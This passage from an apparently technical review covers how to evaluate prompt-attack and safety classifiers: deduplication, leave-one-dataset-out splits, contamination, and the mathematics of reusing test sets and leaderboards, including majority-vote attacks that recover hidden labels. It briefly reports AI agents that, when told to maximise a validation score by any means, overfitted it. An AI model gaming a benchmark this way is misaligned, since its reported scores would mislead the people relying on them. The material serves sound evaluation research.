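"How do I reset my office door code" and "How do I reset my front door code" each have seven two-word runs. They share five of the nine distinct runs between them, so their similarity is 5/9, or 0.56. Changing one word in the middle of a 100-word prompt would leave 97 of 101 runs in common, a similarity of 0.96. With a cut-off of 0.8, the developer would catch the long pair and miss the short one.

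*Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a vendor's report on its own detector of prompt attacks, uses a cut-off of about 0.8 on runs of five characters. Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation, since 100,000 prompts make about 5 billion pairs, so the report uses a method called MinHash. A program applies a random hash function to every run in a text and keeps the smallest value. The chance that two texts have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each text a short list of values, and the share of values that match between two lists is a good estimate of the similarity. An index then finds the pairs of texts whose lists partly agree, and the program ignores all other pairs.

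The developer then joins matching texts into clusters. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and C are not similar enough to match. Each whole cluster goes into either training or testing. Goehausen and Sousa do this within five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts (folds) and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. They also run ordinary cross-validation, which ignores the clusters, and treat the difference in F1 as an estimate of how much the copies raise the score. In an earlier version, the clustered folds had uneven shares of harmful prompts, which also affected F1, so Goehausen and Sousa now keep the shares even. Their headline scores still come from the ordinary folds.

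The cut-off is a judgement call, so trying several is worthwhile. Larson and Leach did this on one image dataset, MaleVis. Removing duplicates lowered accuracy by 3.7 points when they merged only images with identical fingerprints and by 7.3 points at their loosest cut-off. They also checked how often matched images had different labels, which helps show whether the cut-off is merging images that don't belong together.

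Some copies get past all of these checks. "What's the way to change the entry combination at work?" means roughly the same as the first door-code question, but the two have no two consecutive words in common and a similarity of 0. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They can catch many paraphrases, but a harmful request and a harmless question on the same topic may also have similar embeddings. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that heavy paraphrasing, a switch of language or a change of encoding gets past their check, and they plan to add embeddings.

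For translations, records of a text's source work better than any comparison of wording. For instance, the 17 versions of each conversation in PolyGuardPrompts should share a cluster because they have the same parent. Goehausen and Sousa similarly use parent IDs to keep pieces of one long prompt together.

Shared templates can distort both duplicate detection and what the classifier learns. Every prompt in Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, opens with the same 36-word system message. With a similarity cut-off of 0.8, measured on two-word runs, two unrelated four-word attempts would count as near-copies because of that message (0.81), but two unrelated ten-word attempts would not (0.64). The developer could strip the message before comparing prompts, but the classifier would still read it and could learn to flag the message itself.

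### How far an overlap can move a score

*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes a prompt classifier for Chinese legal and compliance questions, where harmless questions often mention a crime. By hashing the normalised text, Chen reduced the dataset from 3,663 items to 3,551 unique ones and found 28 harmful test prompts that were also in the training file. Chen reports results on the full test set of 635 prompts and on the 607 left after removing those 28. The smaller set has 369 harmful prompts and 238 harmless ones.

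If a classifier catches a share r of the 369 clean harmful prompts and all 28 copies, its measured recall is

(369r + 28) ÷ 397 = r + 0.07 × (1 − r)

so the overlap adds about 7% of the miss rate. A true recall of 80% would come out as 81.4%, and a recall of 50% as 53.5%. Weak classifiers gain most, which makes a comparison look closer than it is. Chen's classifiers had so few misses that the real effect was tiny:

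| Classifier | Recall on 369 clean prompts | Copied prompts caught | Recall on all 397 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word statistics with decision trees | 96.2% | 28 of 28 | 96.5% |
| COGNIT-Guard's language model, before training on this dataset | 84.6% | 24 of 28 | 84.6% |
| The same model after training | 98.4% | 28 of 28 | 98.5% |

Both trained classifiers caught all 28 copied prompts, which is consistent with memorisation. The copied prompts were probably not unusually easy, because the untrained model caught them at about the same rate as the clean ones. But a classifier with 96.2% recall would catch all 28 about a third of the time without having memorised them, so the result is weak evidence of memorisation.

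Removing the 28 prompts doesn't change the false-positive rate, because all of them are harmful. The rate is imprecise, though, because there are only 238 harmless prompts and each false alarm raises it by 0.42 percentage points. COGNIT-Guard's model raised one false alarm, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.07% to 2.34%. Some other configurations in the same report have a rate of 0.00%, a difference of one false alarm.

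Chen removed only exact copies, so near-copies may remain. More importantly, the clean test prompts still come from the same collection as the training prompts. Chen also tested the trained model on 2,100 questions from a different Chinese benchmark, SafetyBench, where its accuracy was 56.8%, down from 60.3% before training. A program that flagged nothing would have scored 67.0%. Chen's counts imply that the trained model caught 24% of the harmful questions and wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless ones, so its flags were worse than random. Mixing 458 general safety questions into training raised the first figure to 34% and lowered the second to 20%. Chen had converted the questions from multiple choice, which may account for some of the failure, but deduplicating the original collection could not have revealed it.

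### Separating copies from a smaller training set

Removing duplicates usually leaves less training data, which alone may lower a classifier's score, so an experiment on duplicates needs to control for the amount of training data. Nobody seems to have done this well for safety classifiers, but Larson and Leach did for their malware images. Deduplication had lowered a standard image classifier's accuracy by 3.7 to 10.5 percentage points on five of the seven datasets they retrained on. It had also removed 58% of the images from the MaleVis dataset.

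To control for the smaller training set left by deduplication, Larson and Leach drew a random training set of the same size and tested on the same deduplicated images. They found this control misleading. The random set contained repeated images, so it had fewer distinct ones to learn from, and it could also include copies of test images. On MaleVis, accuracy was 96.4% with the ordinary split, 90.3% after deduplication and 85.2% with the control, which would suggest that the smaller training set explained more than the whole drop.

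They therefore kept the deduplicated test set fixed and discarded every cluster that had an image in it. From the remaining images, they trained one classifier on a single image per cluster and another on all the images, including duplicates. The full pool was 1.2 to 2.3 times as large, but accuracy differed by no more than 1.3 points on any of the five datasets. Extra copies of training images had little effect on accuracy, so the original drop must have come from test images with copies in the training set.

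A researcher can also avoid retraining by comparing, within a single ordinary test, the items that have a copy in the training data with those that don't. Larson and Leach reweighted the results so that both groups had the same mix of malware families, because families with many copies might be easier to classify. Images without a copy still scored 4.8 to 32.9 points lower on the five datasets. A team with a safety classifier could do the same with prompts, matching the two groups on topic, length and the share that is harmful.

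### Leaving out a whole dataset

Training and test prompts from the same source tend to look alike even after every duplicate is removed. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this matters by training on all datasets but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset. Fomin used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in emails, documents or tool outputs for an AI agent to read. Fomin merged one very small dataset into Mosscap, which shares its system message, so there were 17 datasets to leave out.

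The classifiers are probes, and the main one is a logistic regression on a language model's internal activations at the end of the user's message. Fomin compared ordinary five-fold cross-validation with leave-one-dataset-out on four language models. The table gives the gaps as Fomin reports them. They match the AUROCs to within rounding except for the smallest Qwen model, whose two AUROCs are 16.9 points apart:

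| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

On Llama, the classifier scores a random harmless prompt higher than a random malicious one 0.4% of the time in cross-validation and 8.8% of the time when the test dataset was left out of training. A smaller training set can't explain the increase, because cross-validation trains on 80% of the prompts and leaving out even the largest dataset keeps 86%. Leaving out a dataset removes a kind of text from training, and the other datasets may have no substitute for it.

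The averages also hide large differences between datasets. With a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench when that dataset was left out of its training, but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of the instructions in Dolly and 17.4% of the emails from the Enron archive. On InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, it caught 98.9%, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

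Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. For example, every Enron email is harmless, and every InjecAgent prompt, which includes a distinctive record of tool calls, is malicious. A classifier can therefore label these prompts correctly just by recognising their format. The benchmark from Harsh and colleagues allows the same shortcut.

We can calculate the size of this advantage from Fomin's dataset counts. A program that scored each prompt only by the share of its source dataset that is malicious would be right about 90% of the time and have an AUROC of about 0.97. That is better than the real probe does on datasets it wasn't trained on.

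The source dataset is also easy to identify. Fomin trained a separate classifier to predict it from sparse-autoencoder features, with 96.6% accuracy. These re-express the activations as a long list of mostly inactive features that are meant to be easier to interpret. Accuracy was 89.1% with the raw activations that the main probe uses.

Leaving a dataset out of training also lowered accuracy on datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts. On Jayavibhav, where half of the prompts are malicious and knowing the source doesn't help to classify them, accuracy was 94.5% on the dataset's own test split and 69.1% when Fomin left the dataset out of training. On SafeGuard, another mixed dataset, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. Fomin reports an average gap of 12.5 percentage points for five mixed datasets, after excluding one that is 95% malicious. Prompts within a dataset may share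 wording, attack methods or labelling habits that help a classifier separate harmful from harmless prompts in that dataset but not in others.

Fomin also looked for individual features that work as shortcuts. For each sparse-autoencoder feature j, let w_j be its weight in the classifier trained on everything, and w_j(−i) its weight when dataset i is missing. The retention score is the worst case over all datasets:

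r_j = min over i of w_j(−i) ÷ w_j

A feature with a score near 1 is about equally useful whichever dataset is left out, and a low score means its weight depended on one dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama, 14 scored below 0.5. But when Fomin removed those 14, AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The gap is well established for these probes, but it is less clear how much of it is due to formatting and how much to unfamiliar attacks, because a new dataset usually differs in both.

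Part of the fall in AUROC could come from how Fomin combined the results. A different classifier scores each left-out dataset, and some classifiers may give higher scores overall than others. Pooling their scores would then rank some harmless prompts above malicious ones, even if each classifier ranked its own prompts well. The accuracy figures for single datasets don't have this problem, and most of them fall too.

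Duplicates matter less here. Fomin found that 10.5% of the collection consisted of exact copies across datasets, all of them harmless prompts. Leaving out one dataset still leaves copies of some of its prompts in the training data, so the harmless datasets probably look a little easier than they should. Fomin expects that removing the copies would, if anything, widen the gap.

**Seven remedies that failed.** Fomin tried six standard fixes on Llama and one on Gemma:

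| Remedy | Change in accuracy on left-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Train the classifier so that a second one can't identify the source | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the source | −1.75 |
| Weight each prompt by the inverse of its dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight by the inverse square root of the size | −0.5 |
| Give attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
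| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 within datasets, −0.1 overall |
| Switch off 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

The second row is the most informative. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing (−0.02 points), so the source-identifying directions must also carry information about harm. Removing them raised accuracy on one injection dataset by 21.4 points and lowered it on another by 34.4. Fomin tuned these methods only moderately, so better tuning might make one of them more effective. All seven also use only the existing prompts, whereas adding harmless prompts in the format of the malicious datasets would be the most direct way to stop the format from predicting the label.

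Other classifiers share this weakness with probes. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues at IBM Research (2025) trained several text classifiers on a mixture of datasets, after removing duplicates within and across them, and tested the classifiers on nine held-out datasets. For BERT, a small language model, F1 fell from 94.3 to 57.8. The share of harmful examples also fell, from 16% to 3.5%, which would have lowered F1 to about 89 even if the classifier had worked equally well. The rest of the drop occurred because BERT performed worse on the held-out data. Recall fell from 91.7% to 74.7%, and the false-positive rate, calculated from the published figures, rose from about 0.5% to 3%. AUROC fell only from 0.994 to 0.945.

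### Public prompts and newly written ones

Outsiders can't exclude a dataset from a released classifier's training, and they often don't know what the training data contained, but they can test the classifier on new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten released classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard was 57.2 percentage points less accurate on the new prompts than on the public ones, while IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 was 6.5 points less accurate. Young argues that these drops may be due to contamination, meaning that the classifiers had been trained on the public prompts, and that guardrails should be judged mainly on how well they generalise.

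Accuracy is a poor measure for this comparison because the two sets have very different base rates. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, and only 7% of the new ones. (This uses Young's totals of 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts. The counts by source add up to 100 more.) The totals also make it possible to estimate recall on each set, with ranges that cover every possible result on the ten harmless prompts in the new set:

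| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Llama Guard loses 26 points of accuracy with little or no change in recall. It passes nearly everything as safe, so its accuracy is much higher when more of the prompts are harmless. Granite Guardian's recall hardly changes either, and Young names it the best at generalising, but it handles only half of the harmful prompts correctly in both sets. It passed 12.5% of them as safe, so for more than a third it apparently gave no verdict that Young's program could read. Ranking by the size of the gap favours classifiers that do badly on the public prompts.

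Qwen3Guard's fall is real, and far larger than the 8.2-point margin that Young gives for the new set. Either contamination or harder prompts could explain it. Young wrote the new prompts to be less explicit about their purpose than typical benchmark requests, and acknowledges favouring attack styles that seemed likely to work. Difficulty also varies widely among the public datasets, so being public evidently doesn't make a prompt easy. Across all ten classifiers, error rates were 9% to 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, which consists of direct requests, but 55% and 57% on two public collections of jailbreaks. Difficulty seems the better-supported explanation for much of the fall, and Young agrees that the study can't prove contamination.

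A test that separated the two would need new prompts that match the public ones in topic, directness and style, with people rating their difficulty before any classifier runs. It would also help to include a reference classifier that has certainly not trained on the public prompts, much as Chen's untrained model served for the 28 copies. The estimate of contamination would then be

(public − new recall of the tested classifier) − (public − new recall of the reference)

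This assumes that extra difficulty lowers both classifiers' performance by about the same amount, which is false if the reference already catches very little. A suitable reference may also be hard to find. Goehausen and Sousa think that several public datasets of prompt attacks are almost certainly in the pretraining data of any modern language model. A classifier built on such a model could have been trained on the test prompts even if its developers kept their own training and test sets strictly separate.

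### Choosing a split

The right split depends on what the developer wants to predict. In this table, the splits run from the narrowest claim to the broadest:

| Split | What stays out of training | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Individual texts | Performance on more texts from the same sources, copies included |
| Cluster | A text with all its near-copies | Performance on new texts from the same sources |
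| Dataset | Everything from one source | Performance on a source the developer hasn't collected |
| Attack family | Every example of one kind of attack | Performance on a kind of attack the developer hasn't anticipated |
| Time | Everything after a certain date | Performance on later traffic, with whatever has changed |

A random split is fine for catching bugs and comparing training settings, but it is the weakest basis for a claim about how a classifier will perform in use. A cluster split takes little more work and should replace it wherever people have collected, copied or generated texts in bulk. When a developer has only a mixture of public datasets, leaving out one dataset at a time gives the most useful warning, because real traffic will not share the format of any of them. The spread of results matters more than the average, because a deployer whose traffic looks like HarmBench would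 get very different protection than one whose traffic looks like AdvBench.

Leaving out a whole attack family is usually a harder test than leaving out one dataset, but the difference varies. Fomin tried both. Accuracy on direct harmful requests fell from 71.1% with one dataset left out of training to 44.6% with the whole category left out, because the classifier could no longer learn from AdvBench when tested on HarmBench, or the reverse. Accuracy on prompt injections in emails and tool outputs barely changed (62.3% to 61.6%), and on one of those datasets it rose by 9.9 points. The result also depends on how the developer defines the categories. The split is therefore a good stress test, but its score is a forecast only if the developer expects a completely new kind of attack.

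If a deployer has dated, labelled traffic, a time split comes closest to real use, where a classifier trained on past traffic has to handle new traffic. Larson and Leach, for example, trained on malware that first appeared up to January 2020 and tested on malware from the following 16 months. Accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 45.4% for random splits with the same number of programs per family. The later programs were different, and fewer of them had near-copies in the training data (2.3%, against about 18% in the random splits), so the 25-point drop combines two effects. Removing near-copies from both kinds of split would separate them.

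Duplicates need different treatment in a time split. If users keep pasting the same jailbreak for months, later traffic will contain copies of earlier prompts, and the classifier has to catch those too. Deleting the copies would understate how much it catches, but keeping them hides how well it does on new prompts, so it is best to report recall both with and without them. Neither figure measures recall against attackers who change their prompts in response to the classifier, which requires a different kind of test.

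## Mathematical results on reusing a test set

Even with a carefully made split, a score is reliable only while the classifier is independent of the test texts. Developers usually score several versions, keep the better ones and use the results to decide what to try next. The error this adds can be small or large, depending mostly on whether they chose the versions before seeing any scores or in response to them.

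### Classifiers chosen in advance

Suppose a developer finishes k classifiers before anyone opens a test set of n items, and the items are independent draws from one population. For a single classifier, a result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its measured accuracy is more than ε away from its true accuracy:

P(error > ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2ε²n)

The chance that at least one of the k classifiers is off by more than ε is no greater than the sum of the k separate chances. This step is called the union bound, and it gives the inequality from which Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start:

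P(any error > ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the risk of failure the developer will accept, and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2k ÷ δ) ÷ 2n)

With 1,000 items, 100 classifiers and 95% confidence, ln(2k ÷ δ) is ln(4,000), or 8.29. Dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives 0.064, so all 100 measured accuracies are within 6.4 percentage points of the truth. The margin is 4.3 points for one classifier and 8.0 for 10,000. It grows slowly with the number of classifiers because k appears only inside a logarithm.

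The same formula works for recall if n counts only the harmful items, and for the false-positive rate if n counts only the harmless ones. It gives a wider interval than the usual method because Hoeffding's inequality assumes nothing about the true rate. The usual interval was about 2 points either side for a recall of 90% on 1,000 responses.

The bound also applies when a developer tests all 100 classifiers and publishes only the best score. That score is probably too high, but the bound holds for all 100 classifiers at once, so it holds for the one with the best score.

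### How feedback breaks the bound

The bound no longer applies when a developer builds a new classifier from earlier scores. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an extreme case. Suppose the labels of the 1,000 test items are coin flips, so that every classifier has a true accuracy of 50%. The developer never sees the labels, only a score for each submission, and does the following:

1. Submit 100 random labellings, each a list of 1,000 coin flips.
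2. Reverse every label in the labellings that score below 50%.
3. Take the majority vote of the 100 labellings on each item, and submit the result.

The number of items that a random labelling gets right has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of √n ÷ 2, or 15.8. After step 2, every labelling is right on at least half of the items. The average distance of a normally distributed number from its mean is √(2 ÷ π), or about 0.80, standard deviations, which is 12.6 items here. The average accuracy after step 2 is therefore

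1/2 + 1 ÷ √(2πn) = 51.26%

On any one item, each of the 100 votes is then correct with probability 51.26%, independently of the others. The number of correct votes has a mean of 51.26 and a standard deviation of about 5. The majority is right when that number exceeds 50, which is a quarter of a standard deviation below the mean, and a normal variable exceeds such a value about 60% of the time. If Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z, the general result is

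measured accuracy ≈ Φ(√(2k ÷ πn)) ≈ 1/2 + √(k ÷ n) ÷ π

where the second approximation requires k to be well below n. This table applies the formulas to 1,000 items:

| Random labellings | Error bound for that many fixed classifiers, in points | Measured accuracy of the vote | Excess over the true 50%, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.9 | 55% | 5 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 60% | 10 |
| 400 | 7.0 | 69% | 19 |
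| 1,000 | 7.3 | 79% | 29 |

The bound still holds for the random labellings, but not for the final submission, because the developer built it from their scores. Each score reveals a little about the hidden labels, and the vote combines this information.

Blum and Hardt discard the labellings that score below half, which leaves about 50 votes and a measured accuracy of about 57%. Reversing them instead comes from the code in Hardt's *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), which also includes a proof that the earlier paper left out. Rounding the scores is a weak defence, because Blum and Hardt's theorem holds even if each score is wrong by up to 1 ÷ √n, about 3 percentage points for 1,000 items.

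Developers do a mild form of coin-flipping when they train many versions of a safety classifier that differ mainly by chance, keep the ones that score slightly higher and average them. They can learn far more about a test set from individual errors than from scores. Someone who submits "harmful" for every item and sees which answers are wrong learns every label at once. The mathematical results about scores therefore don't cover a team that studies its benchmark errors, as HaloGuard's developers did.

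### Two ways to ration feedback

The safest response is to use a fresh test set after every decision, but labelled texts are expensive. The alternative is to have the developer query the test set through a program that limits what each answer reveals.

Dwork and colleagues call their version a reusable holdout. The program holds both the training set and the test set, and it has an allowed gap T and a budget B. When the developer asks for a classifier's accuracy, it follows these steps:

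1. Compute the accuracy on the training set and on the test set.
2. If the two differ by less than T, adjusted by a little random noise, return the training accuracy.
3. Otherwise, return the test accuracy with random noise added, and reduce B by one.
4. Stop answering when B reaches zero.

In step 2, the developer learns only that the two figures are close. In step 3, the noise hides the effect of any single test item. The proof uses differential privacy, which means that replacing one item in the test set barely changes the probability of any answer. The developer can therefore learn almost nothing about individual items, which makes it hard to fit a classifier to them.

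With high probability, every answer is then within a chosen tolerance τ of the true value, as long as fewer than B classifiers have a training accuracy that is wrong by more than τ ÷ 2. The required number of test items grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but it also grows with B. One test set can therefore be enough for a very large number of questions if few of them expose overfitting.

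Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on artificial data. They generated 10,000 training items and 10,000 test items, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no attribute could predict the label. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. On the ordinary test set, this classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy was off by up to 4 points, which was the allowed gap. When 20 of the attributes were weakly correlated with the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

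A safety classifier could use up the budget quickly. Large models often label their training texts almost perfectly, so the training and test accuracies would differ by more than T nearly every time. But the proof still holds if the training accuracy is replaced by a figure from any other source, so a developer could use a second held-out split instead of the training set in this comparison.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder promises less. It gives an accurate score only for the best classifier so far, which is what a leaderboard needs. The organiser picks a step size η, and for each submission the program compares the new score with the best one:

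1. If the new score beats the best by more than η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, and make it the new best.
2. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

Accuracy can't rise by η more than about 1 ÷ η times. A list of when the rises happened and what the new scores were therefore describes the whole history of feedback, so the number of possible histories is limited. Because a developer's next classifier depends only on the history so far, the set of all classifiers the developer could submit is fixed before anyone uses the test set, and the union bound applies to it. The resulting error is of order (log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3).

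The Ladder also weakens the majority vote. Random labellings soon stop beating the best score so far, so only about log k of them get any feedback, which leaves few useful votes to combine.

It is hard to choose η before a competition starts, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that requires an improvement of one standard error, calculated from the items on which the new and the best submissions differ. When they replayed 1,785 submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, with this version, only a few places in the top ten changed. These changes matter little because, after correcting for the number of comparisons, only the eighth and ninth submissions differed significantly from the first.

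The drawback for developers is that they don't learn how far a failed version fell short. The organiser also has to stop people from opening several accounts, or use a stricter form of the method that applies its rule to each rank of the leaderboard instead of each team.

### What the guarantees cost

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, take the Ladder further. Their program answers each submission with one bit, saying whether it beat the best so far, and stops after a set number of improvements. If it allows at most T submissions, the number of possible histories up to the j-th improvement is

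N = (T − 1)! ÷ ((j − 1)! × (T − j)!)

and the error bound is √(ln(2N ÷ δ) ÷ 2n), with the total risk of failure shared among the improvements. For 5,000 test items, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the error is no more than 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh.

The next table shows how many test items each method needs to keep errors within 10 points at 95% confidence, calculated from the published bounds. The Ladder row uses the best step size, and the reusable holdout row uses a budget of ten.

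| Method | Which scores are accurate | Items for 100 classifiers | Items for 100,000 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classifiers fixed in advance | All | 415 | 760 |
| Fresh test set for each classifier | All | 41,500 | 76 million |
| Reusable holdout | All, while the budget lasts | 14 million | 24 million |
| Ladder | The best so far | 34,000 | 59,000 |
| One-bit Ladder, at most seven improvements | The best so far | 1,300 | 3,400 |

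For 100 classifiers, the Ladder's guarantee requires almost as many test items as using a new test set each time, and the reusable holdout's guarantee is useless. The real errors are probably far smaller than these guarantees allow, because the proofs cover the worst possible developer and use generous constants. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof aren't intended for direct use, and their experiment worked with 10,000 test items. Still, a safety team with 1,000 harmful test responses can't cite either theorem as evidence that its reported recall is right. Only the one-bit version has a guarantee that is practical with 1,000 responses.

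Withholding full scores may not reduce progress much. Bertran and colleagues had AI agents, built on Anthropic's Claude, develop models for eight tasks by editing training code and testing the results. Agents that received one bit of feedback per submission did at least as well as those that received full scores. None of the tasks was safety classification, although one was to train a reward model on human judgements to score a chatbot's answers.

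The Ladder resists the majority-vote attack because random labellings stop beating the best score so far. Hardt later found an attack that works when the attacker already knows some of the labels, perhaps because part of the test set is easy. The attacker can answer some easy items wrongly at first and correct a few more with each submission, while guessing at random on the difficult items. The score keeps rising, so the Ladder keeps publishing it, and each published score also gives information about the random guesses.

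Hardt used this idea to prove that if a method publishes scores close to the measured ones whenever it gives feedback, its error cannot shrink faster than n^(−1/3). His improved method, the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise both to the comparison with the best score and to the published score. Its error shrinks roughly as n^(−0.4), so halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many items, compared with eight times for the original Ladder and four times for classifiers fixed in advance. He also showed that any further improvement would lead to a better method than any now known for a harder problem, estimating the accuracy of every classifier an adaptive developer submits.

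In Hardt's simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3 ÷ √n removed most of the benefit of the majority vote. That standard deviation is about 1 percentage point with 100,000 test items but 9.5 points with 1,000, which is much larger than the differences between leading safety classifiers.

### Several scores at once

These leaderboards publish one number, but a safety classifier has at least a recall and a false-positive rate, and usually results for each language or type of harm. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied benchmarks whose users can weight such criteria as they like. One version of a classifier might have the highest recall, another the lowest false-positive rate and a third the best compromise. Each is the best under some weighting, so each can receive feedback.

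With k submissions and a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with log k, as it does for a single score. But if the number of criteria reaches the order of log k, the test set may need to grow with √k. For 10,000 submissions, log k is about 9 and √k is 100. Reporting two rates keeps the slower growth, but a table of 15 types of harm in 17 languages might require the faster growth if developers respond to every cell. The problem is much milder when users can compare classifiers on only one criterion at a time, without combining criteria.

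Allouah and Duchi also ran attacks on saved results from four language-model benchmarks. They chose two models and generated random rules for which one should answer each question. They submitted up to 32,768 of these combinations, then used majority vote to merge those that received favourable feedback into a final combination. They counted a "false winner" when this final combination ranked first on the reused part of the benchmark but not on a held-out part. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the average score, 48.5% of trials ended with a false winner. When it revealed the scores on each task for any submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task, the figure was 95.2%. On one benchmark, HELM Lite, the figures were 0.8% and 99.2%.

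No ordinary team submits thousands of random combinations, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development runs into this problem. But the results weaken the common argument that a leaderboard stays reliable because researchers react only to clear new records, since with enough criteria there is almost always some new record.

### How much harm reuse has done in practice

Researchers have reused some test sets for years without the damage possible in the worst case. Recht and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedures to collect new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used image benchmarks. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that accuracy on the new images fell by 3% to 15% for CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% for ImageNet. The models kept essentially the same order, however, and accuracy on the new images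 rose almost in a straight line with accuracy on the old ones. If years of tuning had produced false progress through overfitting, the models that gained most from it should have lost their lead. The usual explanation for the drops is that the new images were somewhat harder.

Kaggle competitions allow a similar check, because the site scores submissions on one part of the test set during the contest and on another part at the end. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared the two scores in more than a hundred competitions and, according to Allouah and Duchi, found little evidence of severe overfitting.

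Fregonara and colleagues directly measured how much test accuracy improves when training settings are chosen on the test set. They trained 36,000 models on five small image and text benchmarks, trying 30 random combinations of settings in each run. They compared the test accuracy of the combination that did best on the test set with that of the combination that did best on a separate validation set. Choosing on the test set gained nothing in 48.3% of runs on CIFAR-10 and 12.9% of runs on MRPC, a paraphrase-detection task, nearly always because both methods picked the same combination. For 20 of 24 pairs of model and benchmark, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Rankings hardly changed when everyone tuned on the test set, and Fregonara and colleagues suggest that researchers should be free to tune this way if they disclose it.

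The evidence doesn't fully support that recommendation. Because the gain can never be negative, averaging over many runs removes ordinary variation but not the gain. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that a team that tunes on the test set also has an advantage over one that doesn't. More importantly, they drew all 30 combinations at random, without using earlier scores to choose later ones. Their experiment therefore tests classifiers fixed in advance, where theory already predicts a modest error, and provides little evidence about developers who respond to feedback.

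Several things may explain why responding to feedback has also done limited harm. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who attend only to clear improvements are in effect running the Ladder by hand. Models trained for the same benchmark may also make similar predictions, so that a thousand submissions contain far fewer than a thousand distinct attempts.

Bertran and colleagues favour a third explanation, that successful training methods are simple enough to describe briefly and so can't contain much information about particular test items. To test this, they had one agent develop a model using validation scores, then compressed its method into a short prompt. A second agent tried to reproduce the result from only the prompt and the training data. Prompts of 32 tokens mostly preserved the performance. In one language-modelling task, 16 tokens were enough but eight were not.

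They also gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. These gains disappeared when a second agent worked from a short prompt. A safety team could run the same check by asking colleagues who haven't seen the benchmark to rebuild the classifier from a brief description. The check would be less useful for a classifier whose improvement came from 100,000 targeted training examples, because a few dozen words can't describe them.

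The reassuring results come mainly from image benchmarks and competitions with large test sets and a single score. Many safety benchmarks are much smaller and publish their labels, and some developers train on corrections of their classifiers' errors. Nobody seems to have repeated the ImageNet study for safety classifiers, which would mean rebuilding a popular benchmark with its original procedure and scoring old and new classifiers on the rebuilt version.

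### Leaderboards that allow private attempts

Reuse can also bias a leaderboard whose test items are always new. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the score they liked best. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

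Picking the best of 27 versions raises the reported score even if all of them are equally good. Suppose 27 safety classifiers each have a true recall of 90%, and a developer tests each on 1,000 harmful texts. Each result has a typical error of 0.95 points. If the errors are independent, the highest result will on average be about two typical errors above the true recall, so the developer would report about 92%. Using fresh texts for each classifier wouldn't help, because the bias comes from choosing which result to publish. Versions of one classifier tend to make the same mistakes, so the bias would usually be smaller in practice.

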